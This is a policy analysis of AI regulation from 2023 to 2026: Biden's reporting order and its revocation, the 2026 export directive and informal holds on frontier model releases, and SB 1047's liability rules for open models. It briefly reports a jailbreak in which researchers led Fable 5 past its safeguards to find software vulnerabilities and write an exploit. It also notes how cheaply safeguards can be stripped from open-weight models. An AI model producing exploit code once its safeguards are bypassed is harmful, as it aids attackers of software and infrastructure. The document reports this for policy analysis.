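The reporting rule of September 2024 followed most directly from section 4.2. It would have replaced occasional requests with a quarterly schedule, which looks like the growing burden Ng predicted. But it would also have exempted some computing clusters that the order covered, by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It would have given Commerce no power to refuse or delay a model. It would mainly have made the duty harder to undo, since an agency usually has to go through a public process to repeal a regulation, while a president can simply revoke an order.

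The cloud rule would have told the government about large training runs by foreign customers on American machines, information that a licensing system might need. However, the idea of checking cloud customers' identities came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed at the end of his first term to counter foreign hackers and which Biden's Executive Order 14110 cites. Biden's order added the reports on AI training. The cloud rule therefore built on both the older policy and the reporting duties for American developers.

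### The export license

The January 2025 rule is the best evidence for the critics in this period because it created a real licensing requirement. ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, explained at the time that anyone exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would need a license, and that Commerce would apply a presumption of denial. Open-weight models were exempt.

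But the license was only for sending weights abroad. A company could still train a model in the United States and sell access to it without permission. The rule also did not apply if the company published the weights for anyone to download. A licensing system meant to keep dangerous models off the market would be unlikely to exempt published weights, because their release cannot be reversed.

The export rule also had a different legal basis. The government had long required licenses for exports of sensitive technology under laws separate from the Defense Production Act, so Commerce could have written the rule even if Biden had never required any reports.

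The order may still have made the rule easier to write. In a 2023 comment on Mowshowitz's post, a reader suggested that the order's most important effect would be to bring terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into government documents. The commenter compared this to fire safety, where a new standard for restaurants is easy to pass if the law already defines a restaurant. Volokh's street-camera example illustrates the same mechanism, in which one measure makes the next easier to adopt. The export rule used the same 10^26 figure as the order, which is some evidence that this happened. But officials were spared only the work of choosing a number and defining some terms. They still needed a separate legal power and a separate reason for using it.

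### Revocation and the one-way ratchet

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also undid many of Biden's other actions. Three days later he told agencies to review actions taken under the AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own policy. The rescission removed the order that the proposed reporting rule was meant to carry out. It also removed the cloud rule's instructions on AI training, but the older order on customer identities did not depend on Biden's. The export rule had a separate legal basis and survived until May, when Commerce announced its rescission two days before companies had to start complying.

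Huddleston had expected the administrative state to keep whatever power it gained, but the reporting duty was gone within a year of the hearing, which counts against the ratchet argument. Reason (2023) pointed out two days after the signing that a new president can always invalidate an executive order. Thierer made the same point in a footnote to his written testimony, arguing that Congress should set a more stable policy because a different president could change the order "with the stroke of a pen". Because orders can be undone this way, the ratchet argument is stronger against a statute than against an order.

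However, revoking the order did not settle whether Biden had read the Defense Production Act correctly. Neither a court nor Congress had rejected his reading, so a later president could try it again. The revocation weakened Chilson's argument from precedent less than it weakened Huddleston's general rule.

### Verdicts up to 20 January 2025

The prediction that reporting would lead to licensing did not come true in this period. No developer needed federal permission to train or release a frontier model in the United States. The reporting rule would have made the existing duty more permanent, and the cloud rule would have gathered information that a licensing system could use, but Commerce had finalized neither by January 2025.

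The case for calling the prediction "partly borne out" is weak. Thierer spoke of permission slips, and the export license was one, but he was worried about permission to launch a product, and the export rule did not apply to launches. At most, the order gave the export rule a ready-made threshold.

Thierer's other prediction, that voluntary guidance would become mandatory, also did not come true for frontier developers. He still deserves some credit for it, because the order set out that plan for critical infrastructure, and Trump revoked the order about four weeks after the step toward a mandate was due.

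Chilson's prediction about precedent had not come true by this date either, since neither Biden nor Trump had used the act to make firms in another emerging field report on the safety of their products. Ordinary industry assessments don't support the prediction because they predate the order. As for the attorneys general, Commerce never acquired the formal power to stop a model. No public document from these months shows officials using the reports to pressure a developer, but such pressure would have been private, so the lack of documents is weaker evidence than the absence of a licensing rule.

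All these judgments rest on only about a year of reporting, because Trump won the election and revoked the order, as he had promised during the campaign. If the Democrats had kept the White House, Commerce would probably have finalized the reporting rule, and the test of the critics' predictions would have been longer and fairer.

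## Federal control of model releases in 2026

For more than a year after President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, his administration let companies decide when to release new models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and the administration asked OpenAI to hold back the general launch of one of its own. Critics had expected Biden's order to lead to federal control over releases, but that control came after the order had been revoked.

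| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | White House asks Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview | None; a request | Anthropic complied |
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to federal testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Tests carried no formal consequences |
| 21 May | Trump puts off signing a broad draft order | None | A narrower order replaced it |
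| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary review of new models | The president's general authority | Officials wrote a framework by August |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law | Relaxed for some users on 26 June, lifted on 30 June |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | None; a request | Officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July |
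| Early August | White House completes the review framework | Executive Order 14409 | Still unpublished on 13 October |

### From Mythos to the June order

In early April, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Selected organizations could use the model for defense through Project Glasswing. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed officials in Washington, and the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures.

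By the end of the month the White House had asked Anthropic not to give anyone else access to the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House was apparently worried that the model's hacking skills might reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. No law gave the White House a say, but Anthropic complied. It was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and had little to gain from another fight.

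Neil Chilson, who had warned in 2024 that one president's use of a power would encourage the next, thought this refusal did little harm but disliked the precedent. He argued that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor well-connected companies. Despite his 2024 warning, when the New York Times reported in May that the White House was considering vetting models before release, he thought the administration was very unlikely to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz records both remarks in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

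The same month, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with CAISI. The tests were for information only, so no model could fail one. Mowshowitz wondered whether they would later become a condition of release.

Trump had been due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders reportedly changed his mind, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before any wider release, while the final version allowed up to 30. Trump may also have had little choice but to make the review voluntary.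 In a Lawfare podcast in May, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to require vetting.

Trump signed the narrower order on 2 June. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government early access to those models and help it pick the "trusted partners" who would get them next. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to those partners, so the public might have to wait longer.

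The later argument is about section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) leaves agencies with all the powers they already had under other laws. The order therefore didn't create a licensing requirement or stop officials from using another law to impose one, as Commerce did ten days later.

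### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

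The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, said the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases if the standard were applied across the industry. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but officials have publicly given far less detail to support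 their side.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a quick way to notify one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets it require a license where an export might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found it unprecedented to base a requirement covering every foreign person on a regulation about particular countries. It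 also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export at all. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests it had none.

Commerce could argue that access to Fable amounts to a transfer, because a foreign rival can train its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't matter there, it is hard to see why distillation should matter for Fable, whose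 users never see its weights or code.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote in a letter that a license was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Because Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after the lawsuit began, the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

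Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter before it got the model back. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised designated officials expanded early access to future models that matter for national security, and computing power for the government's own tests. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic presented all of it as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks as an effort to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

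### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. According to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, officials approved access case by case. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted about twelve days, and OpenAI had described it throughout as a request.

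That repeatable process was supposed to come from the framework that Executive Order 14409 required by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials showed it to more than ten companies the next day. Gao reports that those present were still discussing whether to hold another meeting, so the text may not have been final. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that the review was to cover closed models but not open ones.

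Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria for evaluating models. In September a coalition from the left and right asked it to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. The White House still hadn't published them on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders didn't know, starting with which models the rules cover. Nothing suggests that it has published them since.

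On 30 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a separate White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

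### Whether this was licensing

Ball had called the request about Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", and when Trump signed the June order, Ball judged that it created de facto licensing. After the export directive, he wrote in *Leviathan Waking*, on his blog Hyperdimensional, that for any company at the frontier, "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". Ball helped write the administration's AI plan, so he is not a natural opponent of the administration, though SmarterX notes that he was about to join OpenAI.

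Think tanks that usually disagree about regulation reached much the same conclusion. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article about the unpublished framework, argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did. Officials had come to decide what standards a model must meet, who could get early access and when the public could have it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Rinehart (2026), writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called it "an ad hoc licensing regime". Their agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, but they were all interpreting the same few episodes.

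The White House's denial appears in section 3(c) of the order and in the order's repeated use of "voluntary". The Congressional Research Service, a neutral source, lent the denial some support on 9 July, after both restrictions had become public, when it described the order as expanding voluntary oversight "while stopping short of formal licensing".

Licensing in the strict sense requires a legal rule, and the April request and the limits on GPT-5.6 were not legal rules. The directive of 12 June was a legal rule and required a license, but it covered only foreign users of two models that Anthropic had already released. Americans could legally have kept using Fable without permission, but they lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. The White House is therefore right that the United States had no general licensing rule.

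De facto licensing does not require such a rule, and both June restrictions fit that description well. Commerce used a power meant for exports to take a model off the domestic market, and OpenAI delayed a launch until officials were satisfied. Kessler's testimony connects the two and is difficult to reconcile with a voluntary program. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's path.

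The critics go too far in places. Cato inferred that companies that refuse federal tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and it got the directive anyway. It could not have gone through the order's review program, because officials hadn't created it yet. The facts better fit Ball's reading that taking the tests was not enough and that the safe course was to get clear approval.

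Two episodes may also be too few to call a "regime", and the public record doesn't show whether officials held back any other company's model that summer. "De facto licensing" accurately describes what happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July. Applying the term to the permanent system is still partly a guess, because the framework is unpublished and outsiders cannot tell whether it includes anything like an approval.

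### What was left of the 2023 order

Most of Biden's order played no part in the controls of 2026. Lutnick relied on export-control law instead of the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used. Trump's order covers models that do well on a classified test of hacking ability, whereas Biden's used a compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the tasks in the two orders similar, but that may well be because both administrations were worried about the same technology.

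The export rule of January 2025 does not seem a better candidate, although it would have put model weights on the government's list of controlled items. The Harvard Law Review essay gives the rule's withdrawal as a reason why Commerce could not easily have used the list against Anthropic, so Lutnick had to find another legal basis.

Only the testing body survived. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, just after Biden signed his order, to do the kind of work the order had assigned to NIST. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote of nearly two years of joint testing with federal partners, so the testing began under Biden. Volokh's street cameras are a good comparison, because by the time of Mythos the government already had staff who could test frontier models, and companies were used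 to letting them do it.

CAISI may have had some influence on the directive. When a member of Congress asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis of Fable, Kessler replied that risk assessment was CAISI's job. He implied that its work had informed the letter, but didn't say that CAISI had examined the jailbreak before 12 June. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the original safeguards, their assessment is unlikely to have been the reason for pulling the model, and CAISI probably had a larger role in ending the restriction than in starting it.

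The government could also have managed without CAISI. By the start of May, NSA staff were testing Mythos themselves, and the June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to cover. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The government also doesn't need a testing laboratory to send an export letter. Britain, a rough comparison, has a similar institute that tests models before release. Mowshowitz points out that the British tests are entirely voluntary and that companies cooperate because they find them useful. But Britain has much less power over American companies than the US government does, so its restraint shows only that a testing body doesn't inevitably become a gatekeeper.

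The jump in hacking ability explains the timing much better. Mythos appeared in April, and within weeks an administration that had campaigned against Biden's order was asking a company to limit access to a model. Rinehart recalls someone from the national security world telling him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Thierer suggested a further cause in a post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He called the directive a significant escalation in central control over AI, but also wrote that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" by inviting controls on frontier models. On his account, Anthropic's lobbying helped create the mood in which officials acted, whether or not there was a reporting order.

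### Whether a law would have prevented it

Supporters of regulation drew the opposite lesson to that of the 2023 critics. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called the White House's improvisation "what happens in the absence of actual regulation", because legislators had ignored years of proposals. Mowshowitz agreed that unprepared governments end up doing worse things in a crisis. In this argument, the slippery slope starts with inaction rather than regulation, a possibility Volokh also allowed for.

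A law that only continued the reports would probably have made little difference. Officials already had plenty of information about Mythos, because Anthropic had announced the danger itself and then worked with the government on testing. They disagreed with the company about how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no accepted way to settle that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find.

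A law that set a standard for action and required the government to give reasons would have helped more. Ball draws a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which must explain in writing what is wrong with a drug it rejects. Companies can appeal its decisions, eventually in court. Under similar rules, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic on 12 June what it thought was wrong with Fable. Such a law might not have prevented the recall, but Anthropic could have answered a specific charge.

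However, a new law would leave older powers in place unless Congress limited them. Even with such a law, Commerce could have sent the export letter, and a California law such as SB 1047 could not have stopped it. Conner seems to recognize this, because he wants disclosure and court review to apply to any federal restriction on a model, whichever law officials use.

People who opposed the early measures face a trade-off, because the law most likely to have prevented improvised control would also have given the government the explicit power over releases that they feared. Chilson's view that informal control can be worse than formal rules gives them some reason to accept such a law. Kessler sided with the administration, telling the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

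### The powers now proposed

Anthropic itself argued in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Two days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by outside experts for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In November he proposed letting the government block risky training as well.

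Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review and perhaps a congressional override. He describes the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The Senate draft of September 2026 would also let the federal government stop a release. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

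A power to block releases is weaker than licensing. A company that needs a license must wait for an official to approve it, so a slow or timid official can hold up a harmless model by doing nothing. Under a blocking power, the company can release a model unless the government acts and, in the better versions, gives its reasons. The difference could shrink if companies became afraid to release anything without asking first, as seems to have happened after the June directive.

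### The verdict on the licensing prediction

The prediction that reporting would lead to a formal licensing rule has not come true so far. No federal law or general regulation requires permission to train or release a frontier model in the United States. The directive on Fable and Mythos did require a license, but it applied to only two models and lasted eighteen days.

The prediction that companies would end up needing permission in practice came true, but by another route. In 2024 twenty attorneys general feared that the Commerce Department would become a gatekeeper, and for part of June 2026 it was one, though under a different law and a different president. Thierer also correctly predicted that voluntary guidance would become compulsory in practice, although he expected this to happen gradually and it took only weeks, under the threat of export controls.

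The fairest verdict on the licensing prediction as a whole is also "borne out by another route", because most of these critics worried about companies having to ask permission, whether or not a statute required it. They were right about where policy was heading but wrong that stopping the reporting order would prevent it, since control came even after Trump revoked the order. CAISI's survival is a real connection to the Biden period, but it is too weak to support the top verdict. That could change if a CAISI assessment prompted Lutnick's letter, but officials have released no such assessment.

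## Developer liability and the prediction of a ban on open models

Many critics of California's SB 1047 predicted that it would end powerful open models, although the bill neither banned open-weight models nor required a license to publish one. They reasoned that a company can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded, so a company that was liable for the results would stop publishing models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested. But critics also made many claims about the bill's text, and those claims can still be checked.

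### How SB 1047 worked

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model, by training it further on new data, would have become the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

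Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The testing plan had to allow for changes that other people might make afterwards, including removing the safeguards, which mattered most to companies that publish their weights.

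The state attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules and seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, which had no such cap and could have been far larger than the fine after a $500 million attack.

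Earlier drafts of SB 1047 were stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March version, and an April draft from the California Legislature is also available. Nathan Calvin, whose employer co-sponsored the bill, listed the last big round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

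| Provision | Spring 2024 drafts | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million |
| Safety duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or follow a plan that gives "reasonable assurance" against them | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms |
| Shutdown | All copies on computers in the possession "of a person" | Only models and copies that the developer controls |
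| Modified copies | Original developer stays responsible, however much others change the model | Anyone who spends over $10 million on fine-tuning becomes the developer |
| False statements | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability only |
| Fines | 10% of development costs, then 30%, with no need to show harm | 10% of computing costs, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Deleting a model | A court could order it | No longer named as a remedy |

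### How liability could end open release

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, made the argument in April 2024 in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compared a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. If the law made developers of such general-purpose tools liable, he wrote, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build them.

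A second essay, Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), gives an example of how little control a developer keeps over a released model. The Chinese model Qwen 2 generated an answer stating that Taiwan had never been a country. After other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, the new version generated an answer describing Taiwan as a sovereign state. By then, Senator Wiener had proposed releasing the original developer from responsibility only if someone used more than 25% of the original computation to change the model. Under that rule, the developer of a covered model would still have been responsible for a version that behaved quite differently from the original.

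Removing safeguards is also cheap. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that people could strip them from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still withdraw it or add new safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone and brought it back with a new filter, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. The same legal standard would therefore be riskier for an open developer than for a closed one, and a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing.

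Several prominent critics made this argument in the summer of 2024. Andrew Ng wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the bill might make builders liable if somebody used their models to cause a catastrophe, and that preventing this was "practically impossible for any AI builder". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, predicted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI".

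Fei-Fei Li made one of the best-known objections in an essay for Fortune (Li, 2024). She objected partly to the liability and partly to the shutdown duty, which she feared would discourage people from building on open models. She was especially worried about universities, where students learn by studying open models and researchers have far less computing power than the big companies.

This prediction is a slippery-slope claim if the harm depended on later decisions by people other than the legislators, but not if the bill itself made release too risky. "Reasonable care" is a flexible standard, and juries would have had to decide over the years whether publishing a dangerous model met it. A legislator who voted for the bill believing that open release would remain lawful could not control the juries' decisions.

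When Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener in August 2024, the draft bill set up an advisory committee on open-source models that could issue guidelines. The firm's lawyer also argued that courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer of open models could obey every rule in the bill and still be sued for ignoring the committee's advice. Chilson expected federal AI guidance to become binding in the same way.

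### How supporters answered

Wiener said that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled and that he had amended the bill to protect open source. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar who favors open models, partly agreed with the critics in *SB 1047*. He thought the original shutdown wording was incompatible with open models because a developer cannot control copies that other people run, but he considered the later wording reasonable. Under that wording, Meta would have to follow safety practices for a large Llama model but not shut down other people's copies, and those people would have duties only if they spent $10 million changing the model.

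Supporters also denied that the bill made developers liable for every misuse. According to Calvin, a developer had not materially enabled a harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the developer's help. The standard of reasonable care was also familiar. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. If a court would already hold a careless developer liable under that rule, the bill added less risk than its critics supposed.

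Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is narrower, because software usually comes with a contract and courts often won't hear negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. This argument is fair for ordinary business software but weaker for a chemical attack, whose victims would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer.

Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the critics' premise that the law should leave developers alone and punish misuse. He argued that nobody can take back a dangerous model once a company has published it, and that forbidding terrorists to use it achieves nothing. In his view, only the developer can prevent the harm without much more intrusive controls on everyone else. Howard proposed regulating the systems that companies put into use and leaving the release of weights alone, arguing that weights are only numbers and harm nobody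 until somebody runs them. This would fully protect open release, but it would not stop criminals who run a model in private, because they would not submit it for testing.

Some of the disagreement was therefore about values. If the bill had stopped a company from publishing a model that could help cause mass casualties, Howard would have seen that as the loss of an open model and Mowshowitz as the bill working. Ng's side was also more skeptical that such models were coming. After the veto, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that rules should rest "on science, not science-fiction".

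### Misreadings, amended text and real predictions

Some of the critics' claims were wrong about every version of the bill. Li wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every possible use of their models, but the thresholds excluded nearly all such people, and Brookings points out that even the stricter standard of "reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean certainty. The attorney general also had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, whereas Li wrote that the bill held the original developer liable whenever someone misused a model.

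The Andreessen Horowitz letter misread the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to the computation used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The letter instead counted the total computation used to train each model, and so treated at least three existing models as having passed the threshold. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* more accurately found that no open model was near the bill's main threshold, except possibly a large Llama model that Meta was about to release.

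Other complaints were fair when critics made them, and the legislature later addressed them. The April draft defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies on computers in the possession "of a person", without saying that this person had to be the developer. Amendments in June limited the shutdown duty to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but another line still applied it to "a covered model" with no such limit. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that the duty did not cover open models once they had left the developer's control. Wiener intended this, but Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out the loose wording four days before Li's essay appeared. Brookings agrees that the text was ambiguous, and the August amendments fixed it.

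The rules on modified copies changed in the same way. Brookings found that under the 16 May version, someone could keep modifying another company's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. The $10 million threshold addressed much of that complaint. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) had asked for improvements of this general kind in early August. They supported the aim of responsible development but wanted the bill changed "so that it does not harm the open-source community".

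The main prediction still stood after these amendments. A company that published a covered model still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with it if they spent less than $10 million modifying it. Most fine-tuning costs far less than that. Lofgren repeated this objection after the August changes, in a statement quoted in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, saying that the bill still hurt open-source development "by applying liability to downstream use". In a second letter, on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats wrote that the bill was more flexible and clearer but still had "substantial problems".

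The final definition of a modified copy contained an apparent drafting error. It listed fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it left out the cheap changes that worried both sides. A developer could have relied on that reading in court. But the developer's own model would still have been covered, and the developer would have had to address in its testing plan what others might turn the model into.

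How much the bill would have discouraged open release depends on the model. If a company removed the safeguards from its own model, tested it, and found that it gave an attacker no serious help beyond what was already available, the company could have published the model with little legal risk under the bill. If the tests showed that the model without safeguards could help someone shut down a power grid, releasing it would have been very hard to defend as reasonable care. Critics were right that the bill would have effectively banned open release of such models.

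Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* went further, predicting that harmless models would soon fall within the bill and that developers would be unable to release them openly. The first prediction was plausible, because training budgets were growing quickly and an agency could have changed the computation threshold. The second doesn't follow, because the bill required developers of covered models to write a plan and run tests, and a harmless model should pass those tests. The expense might still have put off some open developers, who earn nothing directly from each download.

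### The claim that developers could go to jail

The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the most alarming claim about the bill, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted by Brookings). The claim grew out of a provision in the spring drafts that required a company to submit certificates about its model's safety to the state, some of them signed by an officer under penalty of perjury.

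A person commits perjury in California only if they state as true something they know is false, so an engineer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes, harms caused by a model, and wrong predictions about its performance are not perjury. The April draft also protected a developer who wrongly concluded in good faith that a model was exempt from most duties, if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

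Y Combinator's version of the claim was therefore false. Andreessen Horowitz published a more careful version in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, which said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury". This was accurate if "misrepresenting" meant lying, but many readers would have taken it to include honest mistakes.

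The firm made the best argument on this side in its August letter. It accepted that perjury must be willful, but pointed out that officers would have to swear to vague judgments, such as how large a harm a model "may reasonably cause". An officer might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster, and lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less useful. An honest officer would have had a good defense, but people facing even a small chance of prison may be very cautious. Brookings adds that some feared an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision, although prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction.

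The legislature removed the perjury clause in August. The bill still required the statements, but lying in one would have led only to civil liability, as with other false documents that companies submit to the state. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* took the removal as proof that the earlier bill would have meant "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", which Wiener had denied. But the removal doesn't show that critics had read the clause correctly, because Wiener had a good reason to drop it even if they hadn't. It was losing him support, and Brookings doubts that removing it would have changed much in practice.

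The jail claim also had little to do with open models. An officer of a closed company would have signed the same certificates under the same threat. Open-source developers mainly took the claim as a reason to fear the bill, and some repeated it in weaker forms. Howard, for example, worried that a broad definition of covered models could "inadvertently criminalize" the work of well-meaning developers.

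The popular version was wrong about the text. The narrower prediction that the threat of perjury would make developers more cautious cannot be judged, because the clause never took effect. The warnings did have a documented result in the removal of the perjury clause, which Calvin lists among changes meant to address the concerns of people in the industry.

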